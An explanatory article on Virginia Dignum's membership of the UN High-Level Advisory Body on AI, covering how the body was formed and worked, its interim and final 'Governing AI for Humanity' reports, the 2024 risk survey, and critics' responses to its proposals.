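# Virginia Dignum and the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI

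## The Advisory Body and Dignum's role on it

Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist who studies the social and ethical effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She is Professor of Responsible Artificial Intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden, where she directs the AI Policy Lab. According to her biography in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, she has served on the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI and on expert groups at UNESCO and the OECD, and has led UNICEF's guidance on AI and children.

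In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Dignum to his High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). This group of experts had 12 months to recommend how countries might govern AI together. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report with seven recommendations, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Days later UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that took up several of the Advisory Body's proposals.

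### Origin and selection

Guterres first proposed such a group in 2020, in the UN's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, to address three problems. Developing countries were largely absent from the main international forums on AI. More than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles existed, with no common platform to connect them. Public sectors needed more expertise to use and oversee AI. The advisory body would be made up of member states, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups.

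Members of the group he eventually created served in a personal capacity instead, so a minister or company executive on it did not formally speak for a government or an employer.

Three years passed before the idea went further. On 12 June 2023, Guterres told a press briefing that he intended to set up the group and that the alarm bells over generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) were "deafening", according to New India Abroad's *UN Secretary-General calls for AI watchdog* (2023). The UN Secretariat then invited nominations through a public call, the UN's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Nominations closed on 31 August, and experts could nominate themselves.

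Civil society organisations welcomed the call for nominations, but their letter to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, criticised the timeframe and the lack of information about how nominees would be chosen and by what criteria (Global Partners Digital, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The UN's page about the Advisory Body gives a total of over 2,000 nominations, while the Body's draft slide deck, *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The two numbers are compatible if some people received more than one nomination.

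Formally, Guterres selected the members. Henshall (2023) reported in TIME, in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, that a senior UN official had told reporters that Gill's office picked the group with input from other UN organisations. That office, the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (OSET), said in a funding document, *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that it had run the selection jointly with the UN human rights office and had invited UN Women to help.

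Guterres announced the members on 26 October 2023, and they first met online the next day. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google-Alphabet.

### Members, mandate and powers

Some sources give the Advisory Body 38 members and others 39, depending on whether they count Gill. The terms of reference provided for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", and Gill, whose office hosted the secretariat, took the extra seat. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) includes him among its 39 names. The RenAIssance Foundation, whose scientific director was also a member, explained the count in the same way.

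The 39 members were 20 women and 19 men from 33 countries. They included serving ministers and officials, academics, digital rights campaigners, executives from Google, Microsoft, Sony and OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Henshall reported that when reporters asked the UN official about conflicts of interest, the official replied that "impartiality will come about organically" once the various interests sat at the same table. That is more a hope about how the group would behave than a safeguard, which matters because some members worked for the companies that any new rules would affect.

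Under the terms of reference, the group had to submit two reports to Guterres, the first by the end of 2023 and the second by 31 August 2024. The second could include detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI. The group also had to avoid duplicating existing forums, use existing platforms and partners, and respect the prerogatives of national governments, regional organisations and industry. Donors funded the secretariat outside the regular UN budget. Guterres could have extended the initial one-year term, but the UN says the Advisory Body lasted 12 months from 26 October 2023.

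The group could not make rules, create an institution, or oblige a government or company to do anything. Henshall wrote that it would have "little power itself", and its influence depended on what others did with its advice. At the launch, in remarks the UN published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres said the recommendations would feed into negotiations among member states on the Global Digital Compact. The members accepted this limit. When they discussed a possible AI agency in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they wrote that any decision to begin a formal process would "naturally" lie with member states.

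### How the group worked and decided

The members divided their work among five working groups, according to an annex to the interim report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The groups covered opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability (making different countries' rules and standards work together), alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. Ten themes, such as gender, open-source software and the future of work, applied to all five groups.

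The body worked quickly. At a press event in Davos in January 2024, Manyika said there had been 400 meetings "by one count" in just over two months, according to the UN's transcript. The whole group met in person in New York in December 2023, in Geneva in March 2024 and in Singapore at the end of May. The final report lists 47 consultation events between January and May 2024, along with 19 "deep dive" sessions on subjects from agriculture to peace and security.

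UN staff and consultants did part of the work. In November 2023 OSET received up to $63,317 for support in drafting the interim report, including consultants to do research and help write it. UNU-CPR, a policy research centre of the United Nations University, announced that its data scientist Eleonore Fournier-Tombs would be the Advisory Body's Research Lead.

OSET also listed a failure to reach timely consensus on key issues among the risks to the project, and considered it possible and potentially major. It planned to respond with impartial analysis and support for the "constructive framing of contentious dilemmas". The secretariat therefore helped shape how the members approached their hardest questions, though how much it influenced their answers is unknown.

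Both reports say that the text represents "a majority consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". This is a looser standard than consensus in the usual diplomatic sense, in which a text passes only if nobody objects. A member could disagree with a recommendation and still be listed. The annexes to the final report include the members' names, the consultations and two expert surveys, but no votes or dissents, so a reader cannot tell who opposed what.

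Some of the members' disagreements became public at Davos, when a journalist asked about them. Manyika described a difference between North and South, with members from the global South tending to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out. He said the members had also debated early on whether to concentrate on long-term or present risks, but not for long. They also argued over how quickly to propose a particular kind of institution, and Manyika named Marietje Schaake of Stanford University as one of the most thoughtful voices on that question. Schaake said she had urged modesty because it would be inappropriate to claim after six weeks to know how to govern AI globally.

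### Dignum's aims and her account of the role

When she joined the group, Dignum said in Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023) that the UN needed to build on the many regional initiatives and governance instruments that already existed or were in development. She favoured a "multi-stakeholder, networked approach", connecting governments, companies, researchers and civil society without putting a single new authority above them. She also wanted a balanced debate on AI's opportunities and challenges, "without fear mongering" and without playing either down.

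Dignum was blunter in a press release from ALLAI (2023), the Dutch organisation for responsible AI that she co-founded. She said that she had worked in the field for over 40 years and had seen many AI "summers and winters", the cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment in AI research. She compared AI to a car without brakes, driven by someone without a licence on a road with no signs or traffic lights, and said that people should not accept this situation.

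The image is an argument for ordinary regulation. Every fault in it is the lack of a familiar control (brakes, driving licences, traffic signs). None requires the car to have a will of its own, so the image is consistent with the plea against fear mongering, though the two may seem at odds. ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, similarly described Dignum as someone "averse to unfounded visions of the future" who would bring reason to a polarised debate.

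Eleven months later, when the final report came out, Umeå University's *New UN report on AI* included Dignum's reflections on the work, which she called both challenging and rewarding. She said members differed over the balance between innovation and regulation and over AI's role in society, with some regions concentrating on economic growth and others worrying more about ethics and threats to human rights. She thought these differences had enriched the discussions. She said her own role was "sometimes to keep the group focused" and to remind the others not to get caught up in the hype around AI.

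This is the most direct evidence of what Dignum did inside the group, but it is limited to her own recollection in a press release from her employer. She gave no example of a discussion she had redirected or a passage she had changed, and she did not specify which hype she meant. Given her remarks in 2023, she could have meant exaggerated claims about AI's benefits, its dangers or both.

Manyika's account at Davos makes Dignum's description plausible, because such a reminder would be useful in a debate about long-term and present risks. But he did not connect her with it, and she was not among the members who spoke at the event.

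### How much can one member take credit for?

The Advisory Body's terms of reference barred members from representing countries or organizations, so Dignum did not represent Sweden, Umeå University or ALLAI. Umeå University announced her as "the only Swedish representative" because she was the only member with a post at a Swedish institution. The UN's list of October 2023 has "Portugal/Netherlands" beside her name. Her views on the group were her own, and its reports are not a statement of her views.

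Dignum held no named office. The final report lists Artigas and Manyika as co-chairs and Schaake and Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, as co-rapporteurs, but gives no title beside Dignum's name. The body also had an Executive Committee, but the membership lists do not show who sat on it. The annexes on the working groups, consultations and deep dives name no leaders, so there is no public record that Dignum led any of them, though she, like most of her colleagues, may have done so.

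The group's final report fits well with what Dignum asked for in October 2023. In it, the members proposed "a networked institutional approach with light and agile support" and said that they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science".

They fit the group's instructions just as well. The terms of reference already required it to work through existing platforms. On launch day Guterres said the group would consider how to link AI governance initiatives already under way, and he set out AI's dangers "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios". In November 2023, before the members had written anything, OSET described an opportunity to bring existing initiatives together "in a networked fashion". Dignum arrived with aims that the UN shared, which may be one reason it chose her. The resemblance between her aims and the reports therefore doesn't show how much influence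 she had.

Dignum's work outside the meetings is easier to establish. On 9 January 2024, less than three weeks after the interim report appeared, she presented it in an online public lecture, TU Wien's *Global Governance of AI* (2024). The final report does not list the lecture among its consultation events, so it seems to have been her own outreach, outside the official programme. In 2025, after the Advisory Body's term had ended, she was lead author of the AI Policy Lab's *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), which made detailed proposals for the institutions that were to follow the Advisory Body.

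## The interim report of December 2023 and the response to it

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after Guterres announced its members. The members described what was wrong with global AI governance, set out five principles for improving it, and listed seven functions that international institutions should perform, but did not propose an institution. The United Nations' press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), invited comments until 31 March 2024.

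### The "global governance deficit"

The members saw a "global governance deficit" in AI. AI systems crossed borders easily, but most regulation applied only within them. A few companies in even fewer countries developed the technology and collected most of the rewards, and the harms fell unevenly. The many sets of AI principles used similar language, but there was no global agreement on how to put them into practice. In many countries, developers and users of AI were in effect regulating themselves.

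The members also shared Guterres's 2020 concern that the global South had little part in the discussions. In the UN News interview *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*, Artigas went further and said that all the discussions had taken place within a few companies and governments in the global North. This was an overstatement, since the nine governance initiatives that the members had reviewed included China's rules for AI services.

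The members thought the UN could help because every country belongs to it and has accepted its Charter, though they conceded that it "holds no panacea". They also warned about "missed uses", the benefits people lose when they are too cautious about AI. They called trying to list every AI risk for all time "a fool's errand" and sorted risks by who or what might suffer, from individuals and groups to economies and ecosystems. They mentioned the possibility that uncontrollable AI could threaten humanity's existence, and noted the debate over whether and how to assess that risk.

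### The five principles and seven functions

The five guiding principles were, in plain terms:

1. Everyone should be able to benefit from AI, and every country should be able to take part in governing it.
2. Governments should govern AI in the public interest, with binding rules as well as self-regulation by companies.
3. Governments should develop rules for AI together with rules for data, and encourage "data commons", shared pools of data for public purposes.
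4. AI governance should seek the support of all countries, connect existing institutions, and involve companies, researchers and civil society.
5. AI governance should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

The seven functions describe work that somebody would have to do to apply these principles:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it may do, including "horizon scanning", the search for risks that are only beginning to appear.
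2. Make different countries' rules work together, and keep them consistent with international norms, through a framework that UN members would endorse.
3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety practices and methods of managing risk, for example by linking national AI safety institutes.
4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit, with support such as liability rules and arrangements for testing products across borders.
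5. Share talent, computing power, data and open-source models internationally, so that more countries can build AI of their own.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Hold governments and companies to agreed norms, some of which might have to be legally binding.

The order runs from "softer" to "harder" functions, roughly from giving advice to enforcing rules. The members also divided the work into 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. They allowed 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment, and 36 months each for enforcement, verification, and an emergency capacity that would include "off-switches".

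### Why functions came before institutions

The members called their approach "form follows function". They had looked at 11 existing organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They concluded that they could not copy any of them exactly, because AI has so many uses and affects so many groups. But they could learn something different from each, such as how the IPCC builds scientific consensus or how the IAEA monitors compliance.

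Proposing a specific institution first would have settled much about its tasks in advance. Calling for "an IAEA for AI", for example, means treating inspection as a central task, and a government that opposes inspections may reject the whole plan, including the parts it likes. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres later defended the lack of a specific proposal as "the right thing to do because we are opening a discussion".

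The first function was scientific assessment. The members said that no authoritative body produced independent assessments of AI's future that drew on many disciplines and all regions. They proposed that experts report perhaps every six months, agree with companies on access to information, and produce shared assessments of risk. A smaller task was to classify AI models on a scale from "untenable" risk to low or no risk. The members modelled the work on the IPCC and thought it could begin within a year.

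It makes sense to ask who should perform a function only after deciding what the function is. A new panel, an existing UN agency or a network of research institutes could all be candidates. Enforcement is different, because no panel of volunteers could compel a government to comply. According to the final report, participants in the 2024 consultation said that harder functions such as enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions to perform them.

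### Dignum's lecture of 9 January 2024

Dignum gave an hour-long lecture on the interim report in TU Wien's Digital Humanism series, and George Metakides of the Digital Enlightenment Forum moderated. The version of the abstract in EURIDICE's *DigHum Lecture* (2024) calls the report "an important step towards world-wide governance of AI". It presents the functions, such as scanning for risks and supporting international collaboration, as the report's central proposal. It also mentions recommendations to improve accountability and give all countries an equitable voice.

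Almost all of this wording comes from the United Nations press release, except for the judgement that the report was an important step. The abstract also refers to Dignum in the third person, so the organisers may have written it. It is therefore weak evidence of which parts of the report she thought most important. TU Wien published her slides and a recording of the talk.

### The main criticisms and the final report's answers

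David Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, welcomed the members' attention to concentrated power and to people outside the main centres of AI development. But in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), he found the principles too abstract to guide decisions. He was surprised that a report based on human rights law never mentioned the UN's own human rights office, and wanted that office to have a central role.

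The final report only partly addressed this. It stated that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance", but it listed the office among the UN bodies that could contribute to a policy dialogue, which falls short of a central role.

Kaye also asked why interoperability was the answer to concentrated power, since countries with different needs might reasonably want different rules, and harmonised rules might mainly help multinational companies. In *Thoughts on the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024) similarly complained that people used the word "interoperability" whenever countries could not agree on standards, and asked for a close look at what it meant in practice. The final report gave clearer reasons for interoperability, such as preventing countries from competing to have the weakest rules, but did not explain when different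 rules would be better.

Kaye was puzzled that the members had not considered competition law, the most familiar tool against concentrated economic power. The final report records that people raised fair competition during the consultation, but none of its seven recommendations is about competition law. Kaye also said the members had given little attention to AI's environmental harms. They later held a session on the environment and gave it a separate heading in their list of risks, but they did not devote a recommendation to it.

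Criticism about data had the clearest effect. Participants in the consultation said that the members had proposed a principle on data governance but no function to put it into practice, and had said little about where developers get the data to train AI systems, and on what terms. Gurumurthy and Ashraf's *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report* asked for protection for the communities whose data others collect, and a fair share of the benefits. The members responded by adding a recommendation for a global framework for AI training data.

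This answered the general complaint but not two harder questions. Kaye had asked how a government should choose between protecting people's privacy and making their data available for AI. Nordås had asked whether developers may train AI on copyrighted material. The members wrote that their framework would not create new data rights or prescribe how existing rights apply internationally, so it could not settle either question.

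Nordås had more success with her argument that the members should work out which problems existing bodies could handle before proposing new ones. The final report analyzes gaps in current arrangements, and the members decided against recommending an AI agency for the time being. She had also called it premature to state as a fact that AI's benefits were going largely to "a handful of states, companies, and individuals". In the final report the members wrote that widening digital divides "could" limit the benefits in this way. The change fits her criticism, though they may have made it for other reasons.

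The US government was more sceptical. It argued, in feedback reproduced in the interim report's online edition, that proposals for any new panels, funds or other mechanisms were premature. It objected particularly to the comparison with the IPCC, arguing that climate scientists already had a good deal of shared evidence and agreement when the IPCC began, whereas AI researchers disagreed even about what kinds of evidence should count. It said an AI panel would therefore reflect the intuitions of whichever experts the UN chose.

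The members recommended a panel anyway, to identify both areas of consensus and areas that needed more research. This reasonably answers half of the objection, because a panel can describe a disagreement without resolving it, but the choice of experts still matters. The US government had also asked the members to make clear that they were not recommending action in upcoming UN negotiations. Instead, they described the Global Digital Compact as an opportunity to create more representative institutions.

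### The 2024 consultation

Between the two reports, the members and the secretariat held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts. They received more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. About 350 experts answered a survey on risks and about 120 answered one on opportunities. The final report also includes the three plenary meetings in its count, although the first took place before the interim report came out. It gives the number of deep dives as 18, but its annex lists 19 sessions.

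The Advisory Body hosted a workshop on the interim report in London on 28 February 2024, with the Royal Society and Responsible AI UK. Experts there discussed four of the seven functions in the report, according to the Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024). Wendy Hall, a member of the Advisory Body, chaired the workshop.

The consultation was broad but uneven. Of the 47 events in the final report, 15 are listed under Europe, two under Africa and ten as global. Written submissions came from all regions, but the imbalance in events is awkward for a group that had criticised others for leaving out the global South. Davies (2024) had argued in *Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that the principle of inclusion needed institutions that could carry it out, and the members acknowledged the same concern in their summary of the feedback.

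The principle on international law and human rights received the strongest support across all groups. Opinions differed more on institutions. Some participants wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth", while the members found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

The opportunity survey probably had less influence than the rest. It ran from 9 to 21 August 2024, ten days before the final report was due, and the organisers asked only about AI's possible benefits. They invited more than 1,000 people, and 121 replied.

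### The survey of AI risks

OSET, the technology envoy's office, ran the risk survey from 13 to 25 May 2024. It invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, including participants in the deep dives, and then added others whom early respondents recommended. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, and 57% lived in the group's countries. Just over a third of respondents said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

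OSET asked respondents how concerned they were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. They rated their concern overall and for 14 specific areas, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). 71% rated their overall concern 4 or 5. The table gives the six areas of greatest concern and the two of least.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, other countries |
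|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
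| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | Under 50% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | Under 50% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas, with the largest gap on human rights violations (4.12 against 3.49). Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned in 12 of the 14. People who had trained or developed AI were slightly less worried than others about most areas, but their overall level of concern was almost the same. Most respondents expected technical change in AI (74%) and AI adoption (89%) to accelerate.

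The low scores for autonomous AI mean that many experts did not expect the problem to grow much worse by late 2025. They do not show that the experts considered it unlikely or unimportant in the long run. A single rating of "concern" also combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so an expert could give the same score to a common nuisance and an unlikely catastrophe.

OSET also did not draw its sample at random, so the percentages describe the respondents and may not reflect the views of AI experts in general. Many respondents belonged to the same networks as the other people consulted, so their agreement with them is not fully independent support. Only 13 respondents were from Eastern Europe and 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, too few for firm regional comparisons.

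A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had a more demanding design. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. It asked about both the probability and the severity of 24 risks, which makes it easier to distinguish likely harms from severe ones.

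The Advisory Body's survey found that concern about AI risks varied by region and gender. The members argued that a group that left some people out could therefore set priorities that missed those people's concerns. The survey supports that argument better than it supports any exact ranking of risks.

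## The final report of September 2024

The interim report had listed functions without specifying who should perform them. On 19 September 2024, three days before member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended institutions: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of centres for capacity building (helping countries obtain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI), a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small UN office to support the other six.

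### The three gaps

The members wanted these bodies to fill what they called gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. Many countries had no part in the main international agreements on AI. Existing initiatives had no reliable way of working together and could leave the world with incompatible rules. Commitments often had little effect because nobody followed them up, or because governments lacked the money and skills to act on them.

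The UN itself was an example of poor coordination, because different agencies had produced documents relevant to AI without an overall strategy. Using a survey of UN entities from February 2024, the members listed 29 documents that dealt specifically with AI, none of them binding. They found another 27 instruments, such as human rights and labour treaties, that were not written with AI in mind but might apply to it, and 23 of those were binding.

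### The count of 118 countries

For their main evidence on representation, the members took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states had joined each one. The sample consisted of the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

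The seven countries were the members of the G7. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, which no other country could have joined, so the first number could not have been higher than seven. The second number is more informative, especially when broken down by region.

| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
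| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |

The members left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts (UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024). They did not count a country as taking part just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union.

In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024), Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, pointed to other omissions. He was responding to a draft that leaked in July 2024 and contained the same count. He noted that the G7 invites other governments to its summits, and that 53 countries had joined a group supporting its Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. He named 19 countries from the global South that took part in at least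 one of the forums he discussed.

The members had anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that some of the seven initiatives were open to newcomers, but doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough. Governments that sign a finished text also have less influence over it than those that helped write it.

The count supports the fairly narrow claim that most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America had not formally joined any of these seven initiatives. The UN's press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), used stronger wording, describing the 118 as "missing entirely". ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* described them as missing "from any conversation", which was wrong because every UN member state had taken part in adopting UNESCO's recommendation.

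### The scientific panel

The proposed panel would have 30 to 50 experts from different disciplines, who would serve as volunteers and in a personal capacity. Governments could nominate candidates, and experts could nominate themselves. The panel's initial term would be three to five years, which the Secretary-General could extend after a review.

The panel would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agreed and where they needed more research. It would also publish a quarterly digest on an area where AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, such as health or agriculture. It could issue other reports whenever a new risk or a serious gap in governance appeared. The panel would mostly collect and explain existing research, including the scientific report on advanced AI that the UK government had commissioned.

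The members modeled the panel partly on the IPCC, whose reports they credited with giving governments a shared base of knowledge that made it easier to cooperate on climate change. They also wanted the panel's findings to inform the policy dialogue, much as the IPCC's inform the annual UN climate conference.

But, as in the interim report, the advisory body did not think the UN should copy an existing institution exactly, and the panel's design reflects some of the reasons. The IPCC publishes its main assessments years apart, which would be too slow for AI, so the panel would issue quarterly digests and ad hoc warnings. AI research also depends heavily on private companies, partly because of the cost of computing power. Kerry pointed out that, unlike climate data, most data about AI is unavailable or known only to a small group of experts.

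This is a problem for the panel too. The members wanted the panel to reduce the imbalance of information between AI companies and everyone else, but did not propose giving it any right to demand information, so it would depend on what companies published or chose to share.

### The policy dialogue

Governments would discuss the panel's reports at a policy dialogue, which would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting could focus on AI's opportunities and the other on its risks. At each meeting, governments would present their national approaches, and then companies and civil society groups would contribute.

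The participants would exchange good practice, paying attention to human rights and economic development, and try to make their rules more compatible. The Advisory Body called it "impossible and undesirable" for them to govern every aspect of AI, because countries had different interests. It suggested workshops on particular problems, including the use of competition law against concentrated power, a subject Kaye had found missing from the interim report.

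The members thought the UN could offer a more stable forum than the AI summits, where participation kept changing. Brazil, China and Ireland joined the Bletchley Park declaration in November 2023 but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand joined only the Seoul statement.

Governments could also use the dialogue to report significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their agencies. The members compared this to how countries share information about nuclear safety through the IAEA and about disease through the World Health Organization (WHO). But the International Health Regulations oblige countries to notify the WHO of certain outbreaks, whereas reports of AI incidents would be voluntary. Governments could therefore withhold embarrassing incidents, which might be the ones other countries could learn most from.

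### Capacity building and the global fund

A government gains little from a place in the dialogue if it has no one who understands the technology. The members also worried that poorer countries would miss AI's benefits. In their August 2024 survey, 46% of experts thought AI was likely to have a major positive effect on the Sustainable Development Goals in richer countries within three years. Only 21% expected this in poorer countries.

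The members proposed a network of UN-affiliated centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would train public officials, offer online courses and fellowships, and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power and data for local projects. They would also run "sandboxes", controlled settings for testing AI tools. The members called one version of the idea a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory where countries pool money, talent and equipment. Unlike CERN, the network would spread its resources over many places.

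A global fund would help to pay for this. Under an independent board, it would collect money and donated services from governments, companies and others, and use them to provide shared computing, data sets and testing tools. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country a minimum level of capacity, rather than giving them all the most advanced computers.

The members estimated that this would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. They did not explain how they arrived at these figures, but noted that both were less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023.

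They also mentioned a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a language model. The whole proposed budget would have paid for between five and fourteen such runs a year. The money could have gone much further on staff training and small models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language, but it could not have made many countries into leading developers.

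Even the lower figure was ambitious by the standards of similar UN funds. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports work on the Sustainable Development Goals, received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. Companies had given it a total of $83,155 since 2017.

### Standards, data and the AI office

The main international bodies had published 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from 6 in 2019, but terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions. The standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, evaluate them and identify gaps, while leaving existing organisations to write the standards.

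The data framework would set out common principles for recording where AI training data comes from and how developers use it. It would also offer model contracts and encourage data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on terms that its owners set.

The AI office would report directly to the Secretary-General, advise him on AI, and support the other proposals. The members wanted it to be small and to borrow some of its staff from other UN bodies.

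### Why the members did not recommend an AI agency

When Guterres announced his plan for the Advisory Body in 2023, he said he would react favourably to a new UN agency for AI and suggested the IAEA as a model, according to ABC News. The members decided against recommending such an agency for now. Given governments' lack of interest, they wanted to propose something the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

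The members also thought the comparison with nuclear energy had limits. The IAEA rests on a bargain in which countries receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to use it for weapons. Nuclear technology involves specific materials, largely under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. AI has a much wider range of uses, and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The members also expected AI weapons to be cheaper and easier to hide.

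They also did not think every form of enforcement needed a treaty. Countries in the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, review one another's compliance, and falling short damages a country's reputation.

The members named three developments that could justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
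- signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human abilities, which they said was not present in the systems of 2024

Such an agency might set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that countries were meeting their obligations.

The members recognised the danger in this approach, writing that a response that began only once a threat had appeared might "come too late" because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque. They proposed that the scientific panel commission research on when an agency might become necessary, and that governments share information about incidents through the dialogue.

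This would help governments notice a threat, but not necessarily act in time. The members did not say how anyone would measure the three developments or who would decide that one had occurred. Governments might then have to negotiate a treaty, and the interim report had allowed 36 months just to set up enforcement and verification. The members' own example of gradual progress, limits on chemical weapons, took 94 years, from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

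At the launch, Gill said that an agency was unnecessary for now but that the members had not ruled one out. In May 2025 another panel, convened by former presidents of the General Assembly, made recommendations on the transition to artificial general intelligence (The Millennium Project, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025).

The US government moved further away from the idea. In September 2025 its delegate Michael Kratsios told a UN meeting that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

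### Criticism of the proposals

Some critics thought the members had asked for too little. Scott Timcke, a researcher at the African think tank Research ICT Africa, called the decision to set weapons aside "a significant error" in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”* (2024). He also wanted the members to say which kinds of AI development countries should discourage. He thought they had avoided discussing how capital affects who benefits from AI, and had left redistribution as a distant prospect.

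The members wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses, though they listed the UN's disarmament office as a possible contributor to the dialogue. On inequality, they said they approached the fund "with humility", given the market forces and geopolitical competition working against it. This explains why they proposed a modest fund, but does not answer Timcke's point that it would leave the main causes of inequality in place. His criticism on weapons is also strong, because experts the members surveyed ranked the use of AI in armed conflict among their greatest concerns.

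Kerry made almost the opposite complaint. He thought the members had not shown what was missing from existing work on AI risks or on aligning national policies, and that the UN would add a "superstructure" to work already under way elsewhere. He argued that smaller groups of like-minded countries could act faster than a body of 193, and that a network with several centres could survive the failure of one. He wanted the UN to concentrate on giving more countries access to AI, and the AI office to help others work together without making policy itself. He was writing about the leaked draft, but the main proposals he criticised are also in the final version.

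The members accepted that small groups made sense at an early stage, but argued that such groups would later undermine their own aims because countries outside them could compete by offering weaker rules. They also said the UN should build on existing work and sometimes "step aside".

This is a good argument for including more countries, but it addresses duplication less well, since the members gave no test for when the UN should step aside. The question became more pressing when the Global Partnership on AI joined forces with the OECD in 2024. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* draws the lesson from the partnership that any new body "must find its niche and add value".

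Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) combined parts of both criticisms. The organisation found the proposals less ambitious than the interim report had promised, and feared they would become irrelevant among so many other initiatives. It also worried that concentrating the work in one UN office would make it harder for civil society to take part. Unlike Kerry, it wanted the UN to establish risk monitoring and common standards before widening access to AI.

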